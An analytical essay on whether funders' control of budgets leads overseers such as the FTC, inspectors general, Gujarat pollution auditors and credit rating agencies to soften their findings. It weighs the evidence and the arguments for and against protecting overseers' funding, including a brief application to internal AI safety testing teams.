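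Weingast and Moran argued that Congress would pay little attention to regulators if it controlled them well. Congress seldom held hearings on regulators, gave their budgets and appointments little attention and often knew little about their work, which led many scholars at the time to think that regulators largely ran themselves. But hearings take up legislators' time, so committees save them for agencies that get out of hand. In the meantime, committee staff keep an informal watch, and appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their constituents. Congress has to use this "club behind the door" less often when it works well.

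The softening model gives the same result. An overseer that publishes one report a year, softens nine out of ten and faces the probabilities in the table will suffer a cut in 14 per cent of years. A second overseer says whatever it likes to a principal who never punishes reports but cuts budgets in 10 per cent of years for unrelated reasons. Over 20 years, the intimidated overseer can expect 2.8 cuts and the free one 2, so nobody could tell them apart by counting cuts. If the intimidated overseer softened every report, the difference would vanish.

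Since the lack of punishment fits both theories, Weingast and Moran looked at which cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. They measured the views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on honest lending terms. It brought a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and under old laws on fur, wool and textile labels.

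Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. By 1979 its average rating had fallen from 57 to 26, while the full Senate's had fallen from 46 to 38. That year Congress turned against the FTC, and over the next two years it halted a proposed rule on advertising to children along with the agency's most controversial investigations. The press described the agency as out of control. Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted and could not change course fast enough for the new one. It had many cases under way, and its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had come from the staff of the Senate committee whose policies the new members opposed.

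### The objection that Congress was content

The magazine printed letters from two critics of the study. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the FTC, agreed that Congress had made little use of its powers in the 1970s. He thought this was because committees believed the FTC was performing well. In his view, the agency's lawyers and economists chose cases for their own professional reasons, and Congress had no need to frighten them. He also objected that the study concentrated on one Senate subcommittee and ignored the House. He added that the change in the subcommittee's membership had coincided with better business lobbying and a shift in public opinion about regulation.

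The other critic, Paul Chassy, explained the changes in caseload differently. He said Robinson-Patman cases fell because a chairman who favoured them had left, and consumer cases fell because the FTC had begun to write general rules instead of suing firms one by one. He added that Senator Wendell Ford, who chaired the new subcommittee, had a low liberal rating but a good record on consumer protection.

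In their reply, Weingast and Moran accepted that professional habits affect an agency's choices, but asked how such habits could explain a mix of cases that changed from year to year with the membership of a subcommittee. This is a good answer to the idea that Congress simply neglected the FTC, but it does not address every rival explanation. For example, a change in public opinion could have moved both senators and FTC staff. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a weak source consisting of anonymous student notes, reports that the statistics had serious problems and that Weingast and Moran redid them with a colleague in 1986.

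The political scientist Terry Moe published a broader critique in 1987. According to *Moe*, in Wikisum's collection of notes, he argued that President Nixon had done more than Congress to make the FTC active, by appointing two chairmen who removed staff hired through political favours. Moe also complained that the theory assumed congressional control and then illustrated how it might work.

Even if Weingast and Moran were right about Congress, their evidence does not isolate the effect of the budget, because in their account committees influence agencies through money, hearings and the choice of appointees. Pertschuk had written much of the law he was enforcing, so he would presumably have enforced it enthusiastically without any threat. The FTC was also investigating businesses, not the legislators who funded it, so it had less reason to fear retaliation than an auditor who examines its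 own funder.

### What evidence could separate fear from freedom

A change in the threat can help show whether it was restraining an overseer. Suppose a law secures an auditor's funding but leaves its staff, powers and subject matter as they were. If the auditor soon starts to publish harsher reports about the former budget holder, fear is a likely explanation for its earlier restraint. If nothing changes, the threat may never have affected the auditor, or it may have influenced who works there. In the second case, reports should become harsher only as people leave. Comparing reports on different subjects also helps. A threat from the legislature should soften reports about the legislature more than reports about road maintenance, whereas a general decline in skill or zeal would affect both.

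Another approach is to look for work that never began. Rezaee (2016), in *Essays on Presidential and Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*, models an agency that decides whether to start an initiative and a president who can then veto it, support it or leave it alone. Because the agency knows exactly what the president will do, it never starts an initiative he would veto, so nobody ever observes a veto. But the threat still has an observable effect, because the agency starts fewer initiatives under a hostile president than under a friendly one. For overseers, the equivalent would be opening fewer sensitive inquiries after a hostile budget holder takes over, even if no inquiry is ever stopped.

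Researchers also need a record of problems that does not come from the overseer, since its own reports omit whatever it chose not to find. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, built such a record for US agencies from 14,431 criticisms of their conduct by inspectors general, the GAO and newspaper editorials. He noted whether Congress held a hearing on each criticism and whether the problem came up again the next year. Problems that drew a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not.

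This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies anticipate everything. If they did, they would correct problems before the hearing, and the hearing would add nothing. In one of Feinstein's examples, Congress ordered the US road safety agency to set up a system for reporting defects after faulty Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people. The agency delayed until a House subcommittee criticised its head in 2002, and it finished the first part of the system nine months later. But hearings are a different sanction from budget cuts. Committees also choose which problems to pursue, so the comparison is only as reliable as Feinstein's matching of similar cases.

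Finally, researchers can ask officials and overseers directly. Clinton and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 US agencies and bureaus about the relative influence of Congress and the President. Such surveys can reveal undocumented pressure. They are less reliable for finding out whether overseers softened their reports, because few will want to admit it and some will have convinced themselves that the weaker report was fairer. Researchers could partly check serving heads' answers against drafts, minutes and interviews with former staff.

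### When a cut hurts the principal

So far we have described the principal only by a pair of probabilities. Cutting a budget also has downsides for the principal, and if they are serious enough, the overseer may have little to fear.

Ting (2001), in *The "Power of the Purse" and Its Implications for Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, starts from the problem that a legislature that cuts an agency's budget to punish it may leave the agency unable to carry out the policy the legislature wants. In his model, the legislature sets a budget, and the agency then chooses a policy that the legislature cannot see. The agency dislikes effort and has its own views about policy, so it may cheat. The legislature can pay for an audit and recover "slack", the money the agency did not need for the work. The two sides then play again.

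Suppose a legislature wants 100 factory inspections, which cost 8 units in total, and gives the inspectorate 10 units, of which managers waste 2. If the legislature knew the true cost, it could cut the budget to 8 without losing any inspections. If it instead imposes a punitive cut of 30 per cent, the remaining 7 units will pay for at most 87 inspections, and for only 62 if the managers protect their waste. Ting found that a legislature which wants more from the policy than the agency does must choose between "good" but wasteful policies and "bad" but efficient ones. It can accept some waste to get the inspections it wants, or remove the waste and get fewer inspections.

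The legislature's difficulty is partly a lack of information, a problem central to the economist William Niskanen's well-known 1971 theory. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget and that only the bureau knows what its work really costs. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) explains how he concluded that bureaus would extract too much money from legislatures. Niskanen's bureau needs its whole budget for the work it has promised when costs are high, but has money to spare when they are low. The legislature therefore does not know whether a cut would reduce the work or might only remove the spare money.

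Niskanen's critics pointed out that bureau chiefs may want other things, such as an easy life, more than a large budget, and he revised his theory in 1975 to allow for this. Miller and Moe mainly complained that his formal model left out the legislature's role. In the model, the legislature announces the most it would pay for each amount of work and lets the bureau choose, whereas real legislatures make the final decision. For an overseer, this correction matters more than the argument about motives, because somebody else decides whether to pay its costs, even though the overseer may know them better than anyone.

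### Whether this dilemma protects overseers

Ting's dilemma protects an agency only if the principal wants what the agency produces. A legislature that wants safe factories loses something when it cuts inspections, but one that dislikes an auditor's findings about its own expenses may be happy to receive fewer of them. For such a principal, a cut both punishes the overseer and removes the unwelcome work, so there is no dilemma.

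Moe also argued, in Wikisum's summary, that cutting the budget of an agency that fails to enforce a law only makes the problem worse. Budget cuts are therefore effective for making an overseer do less, but they are a poor way to make a timid one bolder, because they take away its investigators.

Overseers often do some work that the budget holder values, which can protect their less welcome work from cuts. An audit office, for example, may keep a government's accounts in order as well as embarrass ministers. The inspectors general's council provided services to other offices, which helps explain why Republican senators objected when it lost its funding. But this protection lasts only while the budget holder can't separate the two kinds of work, and earmarks and riders allow it to fund the useful work without the rest.

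A principal may also need investors, courts or lenders to believe its overseer, and they have reason to care who controls the overseer's budget. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have a serious problem and an independent overseer finds and reports 80 per cent of such problems. After a clean report, the chance that a company has a problem is about 5 per cent. If investors know that overseers suppress half of what they find, a clean report lowers the chance only to 13 per cent. A company with nothing to hide would gain by giving up its power over the overseer's budget, because investors would then trust its clean reports more.

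The need for credibility is a weaker safeguard than it looks, though. It gives the principal a reason to maintain a respectable budget, but not to welcome candid reports. The principal may be best served by a well-funded overseer that softens its findings. Investors can see a budget cut, but they can hardly see an overseer softening its reports to avoid one, so a principal that cares about its reputation will prefer the threat of a cut to an actual cut. Credibility protects the findings only if outsiders can detect softening or insist on funding that the principal does not control.

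The principal must also care enough about what outsiders think to be held back by it. Kopits's argument about the cost of lenders' distrust did not save Hungary's fiscal council. A principal with several overseers may also accept a loss on one of them to influence the others. If a cut loses the principal useful work worth 2 but frightens nine other overseers into softening one report each, and each softened report is worth 0.5 to the principal, it gains 2.5 overall.

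### Publicity, courts and divided control

Publicity can deter a principal from making a visible cut. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a campaign group, urged Congress to make OMB post online, in real time, its decisions on releasing money. Journalists can then compare the dates of a critical report and a late payment and ask about the timing. In the softening model, such disclosure lowers p, since a principal who expects bad headlines is less likely to cut after a full report.

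A principal can get round this by waiting. If the cut comes two years after the report instead of one, fewer people will connect the two, but the overseer's threshold falls only from 1.08 to 0.97. A principal can also underspend instead of cutting. *Who now directs spending* (Grossmann 2025) discusses research by Kevin Angell, who compared what Congress granted agencies over several decades with what they spent. Angell found that presidents had long avoided spending money they hadn't requested, even after Congress limited their power to withhold funds.

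Courts may be becoming a stronger restraint in the United States. Bagenstos writes that the Trump administration's challenges to Congress have led lower courts to abandon their hands-off approach to spending disputes. The Supreme Court at first largely steered such cases away from ordinary federal trial courts and towards a specialised claims court, but Bagenstos thinks it may still end up strengthening enforcement of the ban on withholding funds. Even then, a court order to release money that the legislature has granted does little for an overseer who fears a smaller grant next year.

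A principal made up of several bodies may also be unable to act on a threat. Feinstein found that congressional committees sometimes avoid hearings they are entitled to hold. Only the full Congress can pass a law to punish an agency, and a committee may fear that a hearing will prompt a law it dislikes. Changing an agency's budget is similarly difficult, according to the notes on Moe, because it needs the agreement of both committees and the wider chamber.

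Dividing control of the budget helps the overseer only when the bodies must agree on a cut. Suppose two bodies each have a 50 per cent chance of wanting a cut, independently of each other. The chance of a cut is then 25 per cent if both must consent and 75 per cent if either can impose it alone. The inspectors general's council was in the weaker position in 2025 because either Congress or OMB could stop its money.

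### Resignation and rival funders

The head of a threatened office can resign and say why. This may attract more attention than a budget line does, and it does the principal most harm when the person is well known and outsiders trust their judgement. A principal who expects a damaging resignation may therefore leave the budget alone.

But an overseer can resign only once, and a principal who finds the person troublesome may be glad to see them go. The office then loses someone with a high m, and the principal may have a say in choosing the successor. The threat to resign is also more believable from people who can easily find other work than from those with a mortgage and specialised skills. If a resignation brings no change, the colleagues who stay may conclude that speaking out achieves little, and soften more than they did before.

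An overseer with another source of money has less to lose from a cut. If a foundation or another branch of government would replace half of any cut, the threshold in the model falls from 1.08 to 0.54. The principal can offset this by doubling the cut, for example from 30 to 60 per cent. The principal may also control how the other money reaches the overseer, as OMB did with member offices' payments to the inspectors general's council.

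A rival funder has interests too. Rezaee argues that when lobbyists pay for some of the work of under-resourced US agencies, they gain a chance to set those agencies' agendas. An overseer that turns to an outside donor after a cut may therefore start worrying about the donor's reaction instead of the original funder's. It will be safest with several funders who want different things from it, none of them large enough to do serious harm by leaving. But outside funders can replace only what money buys. A grant can pay a tester's salary, but the tester can't examine an unreleased AI model if the company refuses access.

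## Evidence on whether funding changes what overseers do

The clearest evidence on whether money leads auditors to understate problems comes from audits of industrial pollution in India, where a second team could measure the same chimney again a few days later. Researchers seldom have such an independent record. Without one, they can't tell an auditor who missed a problem from one who hid it, because both can produce the same clean report.

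Studies of credit ratings, company audits and government regulators rely on less direct evidence, which makes them harder to interpret. An overseer that reports fewer problems may be softening its findings, or it may have lost the staff who would have found more. An election may also bring new bosses and priorities along with a budget cut, so the cut may not be what changed the overseer's behaviour.

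### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. The auditor sent the report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had some familiar safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

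*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

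The researchers worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit and left the other 240 under the ordinary system as a control group.

| Terms of the audit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
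| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced rechecks of 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee that depended on accuracy |

Engineering college staff did the rechecks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the staff also rechecked a sample of plants in the control group. Auditors there had no warning, so the researchers could see how truthfully they reported when they did not expect a check.

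### What the rechecks found

For suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, auditors in the control group reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while only 19 per cent of the rechecked readings fell in that range. If the auditors' readings had clustered there for an innocent reason, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply, the rechecked readings would have clustered there too.

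Some of the plants that auditors reported as just below the limit were in fact much cleaner, so the false readings did not benefit them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report narrow compliance by default than to take and document a very low reading. The reports therefore reflected both leniency and work the auditors had not done.

In the control group, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, but rechecks found that only about 56 per cent were. Auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The reformed system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 per cent of plants in the treatment group just below the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks.

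About three in ten plants submitted no audit. The share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the kinds of plant that failed to submit lowers the estimated effect on false reports from 23 to 19 points.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over a limit seldom faced closure or the loss of their electricity, but the regulator threatened or imposed such measures in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

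The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

### The same auditors on different terms

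In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. These firms matter because the reformed system might have made reports more truthful by attracting more honest or more capable auditors, without changing how any auditor behaved.

Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed terms. The arrival of better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because the drop across all firms was smaller, at 15 points. Nor can higher pay explain it by making the firms more careful in general, because they could have spent the extra income on their ordinary audits too.

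A stricter test compares each auditor's reading with the recheck of the same pollutant at the same plant, which accounts for any real difference in pollution between treatment and control plants. Within firms, the estimate is similar in size but less certain. If the reform had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. This test uses far fewer readings because the colleges rechecked only a sample.

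### What the payer contributed

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and whether anyone checked the work, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' control over payment. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably have failed on their own.

If the central pool had paid the fees but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted more work. With random assignment but no rechecks, a plant could have secretly paid its auditor for a favourable report.

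A higher fee alone would have given auditors little reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform raised the average fee by 21,000 rupees, but that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 more. An auditor who began taking real readings would therefore have lost 5,000 rupees, instead of gaining 21,000 by continuing to invent them. They also cite an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

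Two further results suggest that checks and rewards had effects of their own, although neither was assigned at random. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked also began to report more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised those might be checked too.

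The experiment shows that the terms of an auditor's work can cause false reporting and that changing them can quickly reduce it, but not that an independent payer is enough. The researchers warn that the improvement might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

A separate part of the project tested the effect of more oversight without changing who paid. The team's report for its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes extra government inspections by recently retired staff of the regulator. These raised the number of inspections per plant from two to four a year, and the regulator cited more violations. But pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which might have been chance.

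The inspection results were preliminary, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show whether independence works better than capacity. The researchers' explanation was that an inspection is several steps away from a penalty. More inspectors can find more violations without changing how plants behave if little happens after a violation is found.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two best-known agencies, once charged investors for ratings of company bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while companies paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

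*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or bonds with lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

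The increase was modest, averaging about a fifth of a rating category in an earlier summary by Jiang and colleagues (2011). It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P may have been resolving doubtful cases in the issuer's favour, which is closer to what earlier sections call softening. It was not inventing its evidence, unlike some of the Gujarat auditors.

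But higher ratings are not necessarily worse ones. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The paper's explanation is that a company may share more private information with a rating agency it has a contract with. On this view, S&P had been too harsh because it knew less, and being paid by issuers improved its judgement.

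Both accounts could be partly true. Better information might make ratings more accurate on average while an agency still favoured its most valuable clients. Companies with weak credit may also have had the most to gain from explaining themselves, so the pattern Jiang and colleagues found could fit either account. It would help to know whether the bonds that benefited most from S&P's switch later defaulted more often than their new ratings implied.

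Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia that supports the less favourable reading. Among companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, the two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither this study nor the one of S&P's switch suggests that the agency lacked the money to do its work. If ratings became too generous, the likely cause was the client's bargaining power.

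Influence can also come from an agency's owners. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied ratings from 2001 to 2010, when two shareholders together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those shareholders had important investments, and the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so the source of the fee cannot explain the difference. An overseer with neutral funding might still favour the people who own or govern it.

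### Why audit fees are hard to interpret

Research on whether company auditors who earn higher fees do worse work has produced mixed results, partly because a higher fee can reflect both more resources for the audit and more dependence on the client. Suppose two companies of similar size pay their auditors $1 million and $2 million. The second auditor may be spending twice as many hours on a complicated set of accounts, and so find more errors. But it also has more to lose if the client leaves, so it may be more willing to overlook them.

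A larger fee can pay for more hours of auditing but also make the auditor more afraid of losing the client, and these effects can cancel out. If the extra hours raise the chance of finding a serious error from 60 to 80 per cent, but the fear lowers the chance of reporting it once found from 100 to 75 per cent, the auditor will report 60 per cent of serious errors with either fee. A study that compared only fees and reported errors would find no relationship, even though the larger fee made the auditor more likely to find serious errors and less likely to report the ones it found.

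In Gujarat, a low fee was often a warning sign, because it would not have covered the cost of honest measurements. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in that market. The size of a fee is therefore a poor measure of an auditor's independence. Better measures are the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client and how easily that client can replace the auditor.

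### Budgets and the activity of regulators

Most research on public agencies concerns regulators such as the FTC, which Congress funds to check private industry rather than Congress itself. But these agencies resemble a department inside a company in that they employ salaried staff and cannot simply find another client.

*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) examined whether the output of seven US agencies changed after politicians used various means of control in the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded. Political appointments had the greatest influence, while budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations mattered less. Berry and Gersen's study of federal spending also found that appointments mattered.

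This method is useful because it uses the order of events to separate possible causes. Suppose an agency carries out 1,000 inspections a month. A new head arrives in March, and the budget falls by 20 per cent in October. If inspections drop to 700 in April and stay there, the new head is a better explanation than the cut. But if the new administration had announced the cut in March, staff might have started saving money at once, and the timing would no longer separate the two causes.

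Counting an agency's output also doesn't measure the quality of its work. An agency might do fewer inspections because it has fewer inspectors, because its head wants less enforcement, or because it has decided to inspect fewer factories more thoroughly. So Wood and Waterman provide good evidence that politicians can change what agencies do, but weaker evidence about whether money in particular makes overseers soften their findings.

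Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, asked why budgets affect agencies. A cut might force an agency to do less, or it might signal that the president or Congress is unhappy with the agency. Carpenter found that presidents and congressional committees exerted control mainly through the signals sent by budget changes, rather than by limiting the agency's total resources.

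Suppose an agency's budget falls from $100 million to $98 million and it can cover the loss by cancelling conferences. If its inspections still fall by 10 per cent, lack of money is a poor explanation. More likely, its managers took the cut as a warning. An overseer might react this way to a small cut because it fears a larger one, as the theory of anticipated reactions predicts.

Carpenter's findings don't show that regulators were afraid or softened their reports, though. A regulator may follow a budget signal because it thinks elected politicians are entitled to set its priorities. If Congress wants fewer inspections of small shops, an inspectorate that complies isn't hiding anything. The same response from an auditor examining Congress would be much more worrying, because the auditor's job is to report what legislators may not want to hear.

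Carpenter also found that agencies with more layers of hierarchy took longer to respond to budget signals, which made the budget a less effective means of control. From 1970, agencies within the executive branch responded more strongly, which he attributed to reforms in how the executive supervised them. The effect of a cut therefore depends partly on how an agency is organised and supervised.

If a budget change works mainly as a signal of displeasure, its effect is harder to isolate, because an agency can learn of the same displeasure from a speech, a hearing or a new boss. To show that the budget itself made the difference, a researcher would need a case where the budget changed without those other messages, or one where displeasure was clearly expressed but the budget stayed the same.

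### What spending riders reveal

Riders that forbid an activity have a more direct effect than a general budget cut. *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald, 2010) examined riders in House committee spending bills from 1993 to 2002, and all riders that forbade regulatory actions from 1989 to 2009. Congress used more riders when its majority disagreed with the president.

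The study counted riders but did not measure how agencies' conduct changed, so it doesn't show that agencies lost capacity or softened their findings. In this case the restriction on money was clearly a sign of wider political conflict. A rider can still have an effect of its own, because it turns disagreement into a legal ban that the agency can't get around by doing the work for less money.

*Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald, 2013) gives the example of a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1999. The rule would have charged pesticide manufacturers more for processing safety tests, so that industry rather than taxpayers would bear the rising cost. A Republican Congress barred the agency from spending money to complete the rule and renewed the ban in each year's spending laws through 2003, even after a Republican president had taken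 office. In 2004 Congress imposed its own fee schedule, which made the ban unnecessary.

The 105 riders in the 2013 study lasted 4.9 years on average, but the median was only 2 years. A few lasted much longer, including one on eligibility for the Indian Health Service that appeared in spending laws from 1988 to 2009. MacDonald argues that the mere threat of a rider can change an agency's decision. Counting riders can't test this, because Congress may not need to pass a rider if the threat works. Weingast and Moran could not rely on counting punishments for the same reason.

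Mills, Kalaf-Hughes and MacDonald examined letters from members of Congress in support of local air traffic control towers. The Federal Aviation Administration had planned to close some towers after automatic budget cuts, but could grant exemptions. The letters gave members less influence than they had when they could earmark funds. This suggests that legislators' requests have less effect when no budget provision backs them, although the decisions were about local services, not an overseer's findings.

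Poor oversight can also lead to low funding. In a 2007 study, MacDonald and William Franko found that Congress was more likely to remove an agency's discretion as its performance worsened. If legislators treat budgets the same way, a link between low funding and poor oversight may mean the poor work came first. Researchers would then need to know how good the work was before the cut.

### What the inspectors general's figures can show

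US inspectors general oversee the government itself. The recent falls in their staff and audit reports, described earlier, were roughly proportional, as one would expect if the offices had only lost capacity. Investigative reports fell further, which might suggest greater caution, but the government shutdown and the loss of experienced investigators could also explain it.

Counting reports does not show what the offices chose to say in them. An office with fewer staff might publish fewer reports but keep them just as critical as before. Another might publish as many as before by doing quick reviews of uncontroversial subjects. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could record whether each report criticised senior officials, how much spending it questioned and whether it led to disciplinary action.

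The scheme that paid federal workers to resign might provide a useful comparison, because it did not depend on what any one inspector general had published. Researchers could compare offices that lost many people through it with similar offices that lost few. If the remaining reports were equally critical in both groups, lost capacity would be the better explanation. But the comparison would be imperfect, because people may have been more willing to leave offices that already faced political pressure.

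### From hired auditors to salaried staff

The most useful result for a company's own safety or audit team is that the same Gujarat firms reported differently when they worked under different terms. This suggests that appointing honest people is not enough if their job rewards them for favourable findings. But a salaried tester who loses the job may lose an entire income, whereas a Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year. Losing one client would reduce a full workload by about 7 per cent, though it might also damage the team's reputation among other plants.

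A plant in Gujarat could choose a more lenient auditor for its next audit, whereas a company may need months to replace an experienced team. The regulator could use an audit report against the plant that paid for it, so many plants wanted a clean report whatever their real emissions. Managers at a company that tests a product privately may have more reason to want accurate findings, because they can still fix the faults. The pressure to soften findings is likely to grow when they would delay a profitable release or reach people outside the company.

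Closer evidence comes from Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency, cited by Duflo and colleagues. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bonds backed by pools of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so distance from the commercial side may help even when the money comes from the same source. But analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, and their skills and information may have differed.

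Money may also matter less for people who have adopted their employer's outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot psychologically remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors visited a plant for only about three days a year, but an employee who works with a product team every day may come to share its optimism, and a separate budget would not necessarily change that.

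The reform also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat. Some tests of an AI model can be repeated, such as testing whether it can break into a particular practice computer system. A company could have another team rerun the test and reward the first team for accuracy. This is harder for a judgement about whether the model will remain safe after release, because two careful reviewers may disagree and there may be no measurement to check their judgements against.

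## Ways to protect an overseer's funding, and the case against them

The pool that paid Gujarat's auditors lasted two years and used money that researchers had raised. A permanent overseer needs funding that will continue after its first dispute with the people it examines. Governments and companies have tried several ways to provide this, and each takes control of the money from one party but leaves another with some control. Critics object to protecting the budget at all, because control over it is one of the few ways to discipline an overseer that does its job badly.

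### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for protected funding has four premises:

1. The payer dislikes some of the overseer's findings.
2. The overseer values its budget.
3. The payer can make the budget depend on the findings.
4. Nothing else restrains the payer enough.

If all four hold, the overseer has a reason to soften some of its reports, and funding the payer can't change would remove that reason.

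One objection to the claim that payers dislike findings is that many of them want bad news. A carmaker would rather hear about faulty brakes from its own testers than from a court. But it may want to hear privately, or after the launch. It also matters who inside the organisation controls the money. WorldCom's finance chief, unlike its board, did not want the fraud uncovered.

Some overseers seem not to care about next year's budget. DiZoglio, who answers to voters, has kept up her dispute with the lawmakers who fund her, and a head of office who is about to retire may feel equally free. But their staff usually stay longer than the head and lose their jobs if the office loses its funding, so this objection applies to few whole offices.

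An overseer's findings may also have little effect on its budget, because legislators vote on hundreds of budget lines and may not remember what an auditor wrote. This objection is good where an overseer knows its funder well and has seen many budgets pass without incident, but less convincing where it has watched a similar body lose its funding, as US inspectors general did in 2025.

The case for protected funding assumes that nothing else restrains the payer, and this is the premise most open to dispute. Publicity, courts or the payer's need for credible reports might be enough without a special fund. The OECD's survey of national audit offices suggests that these restraints often fail, but more than half of the offices reported no interference in their budgets. Whether an overseer needs protected funding therefore depends on local facts, such as whether its past budgets have changed with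 its findings and whether anyone noticed when they did.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because protected funding might stop the softening of oversight and still have drawbacks that outweigh this benefit.

### What an overseer might do with assured money

An overseer that never has to justify its budget may drift towards subjects that interest its staff or attract attention. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, published research in 2026 on whether AI models restrict free expression. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, this was the Board's first research of its own on a subject not directly related to social media. Meta supplied the money but had no role in the study. The research may well be useful, but Facebook users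 who would have preferred the Board to hear more appeals had no say.

Guaranteed funding can also pay for waste. If a rule had guaranteed the budget of the factory inspectorate that wasted 2 of its 10 units each year, nobody could have recovered the waste. Over ten years, the public would have lost 20 units that could have paid for nurses or a second inspectorate. A funding rule also doesn't adjust when the need for an overseer declines.

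The most serious objection to protected funding is that it leaves an overseer answering to nobody. AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution*, an attack on protected funding for one US agency, cites English kings who waged wars with money that Parliament had not granted. James Madison, who helped to draft the US Constitution, called power over the purse the "most compleat and effectual weapon" for holding government to account. Overseers make mistakes that harm people. A business that faces repeated unfounded investigations can fight each one in court, but it can't ask its elected representatives to cut the agency's funding for further investigations.

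A budget cut is also a fairly mild penalty that legislators can adjust and reverse. If they can't cut the budget, legislators who are unhappy with an overseer must either tolerate it or do something more drastic, such as replacing its head, narrowing its mandate or abolishing it. Protecting the budget could therefore make abolition more likely.

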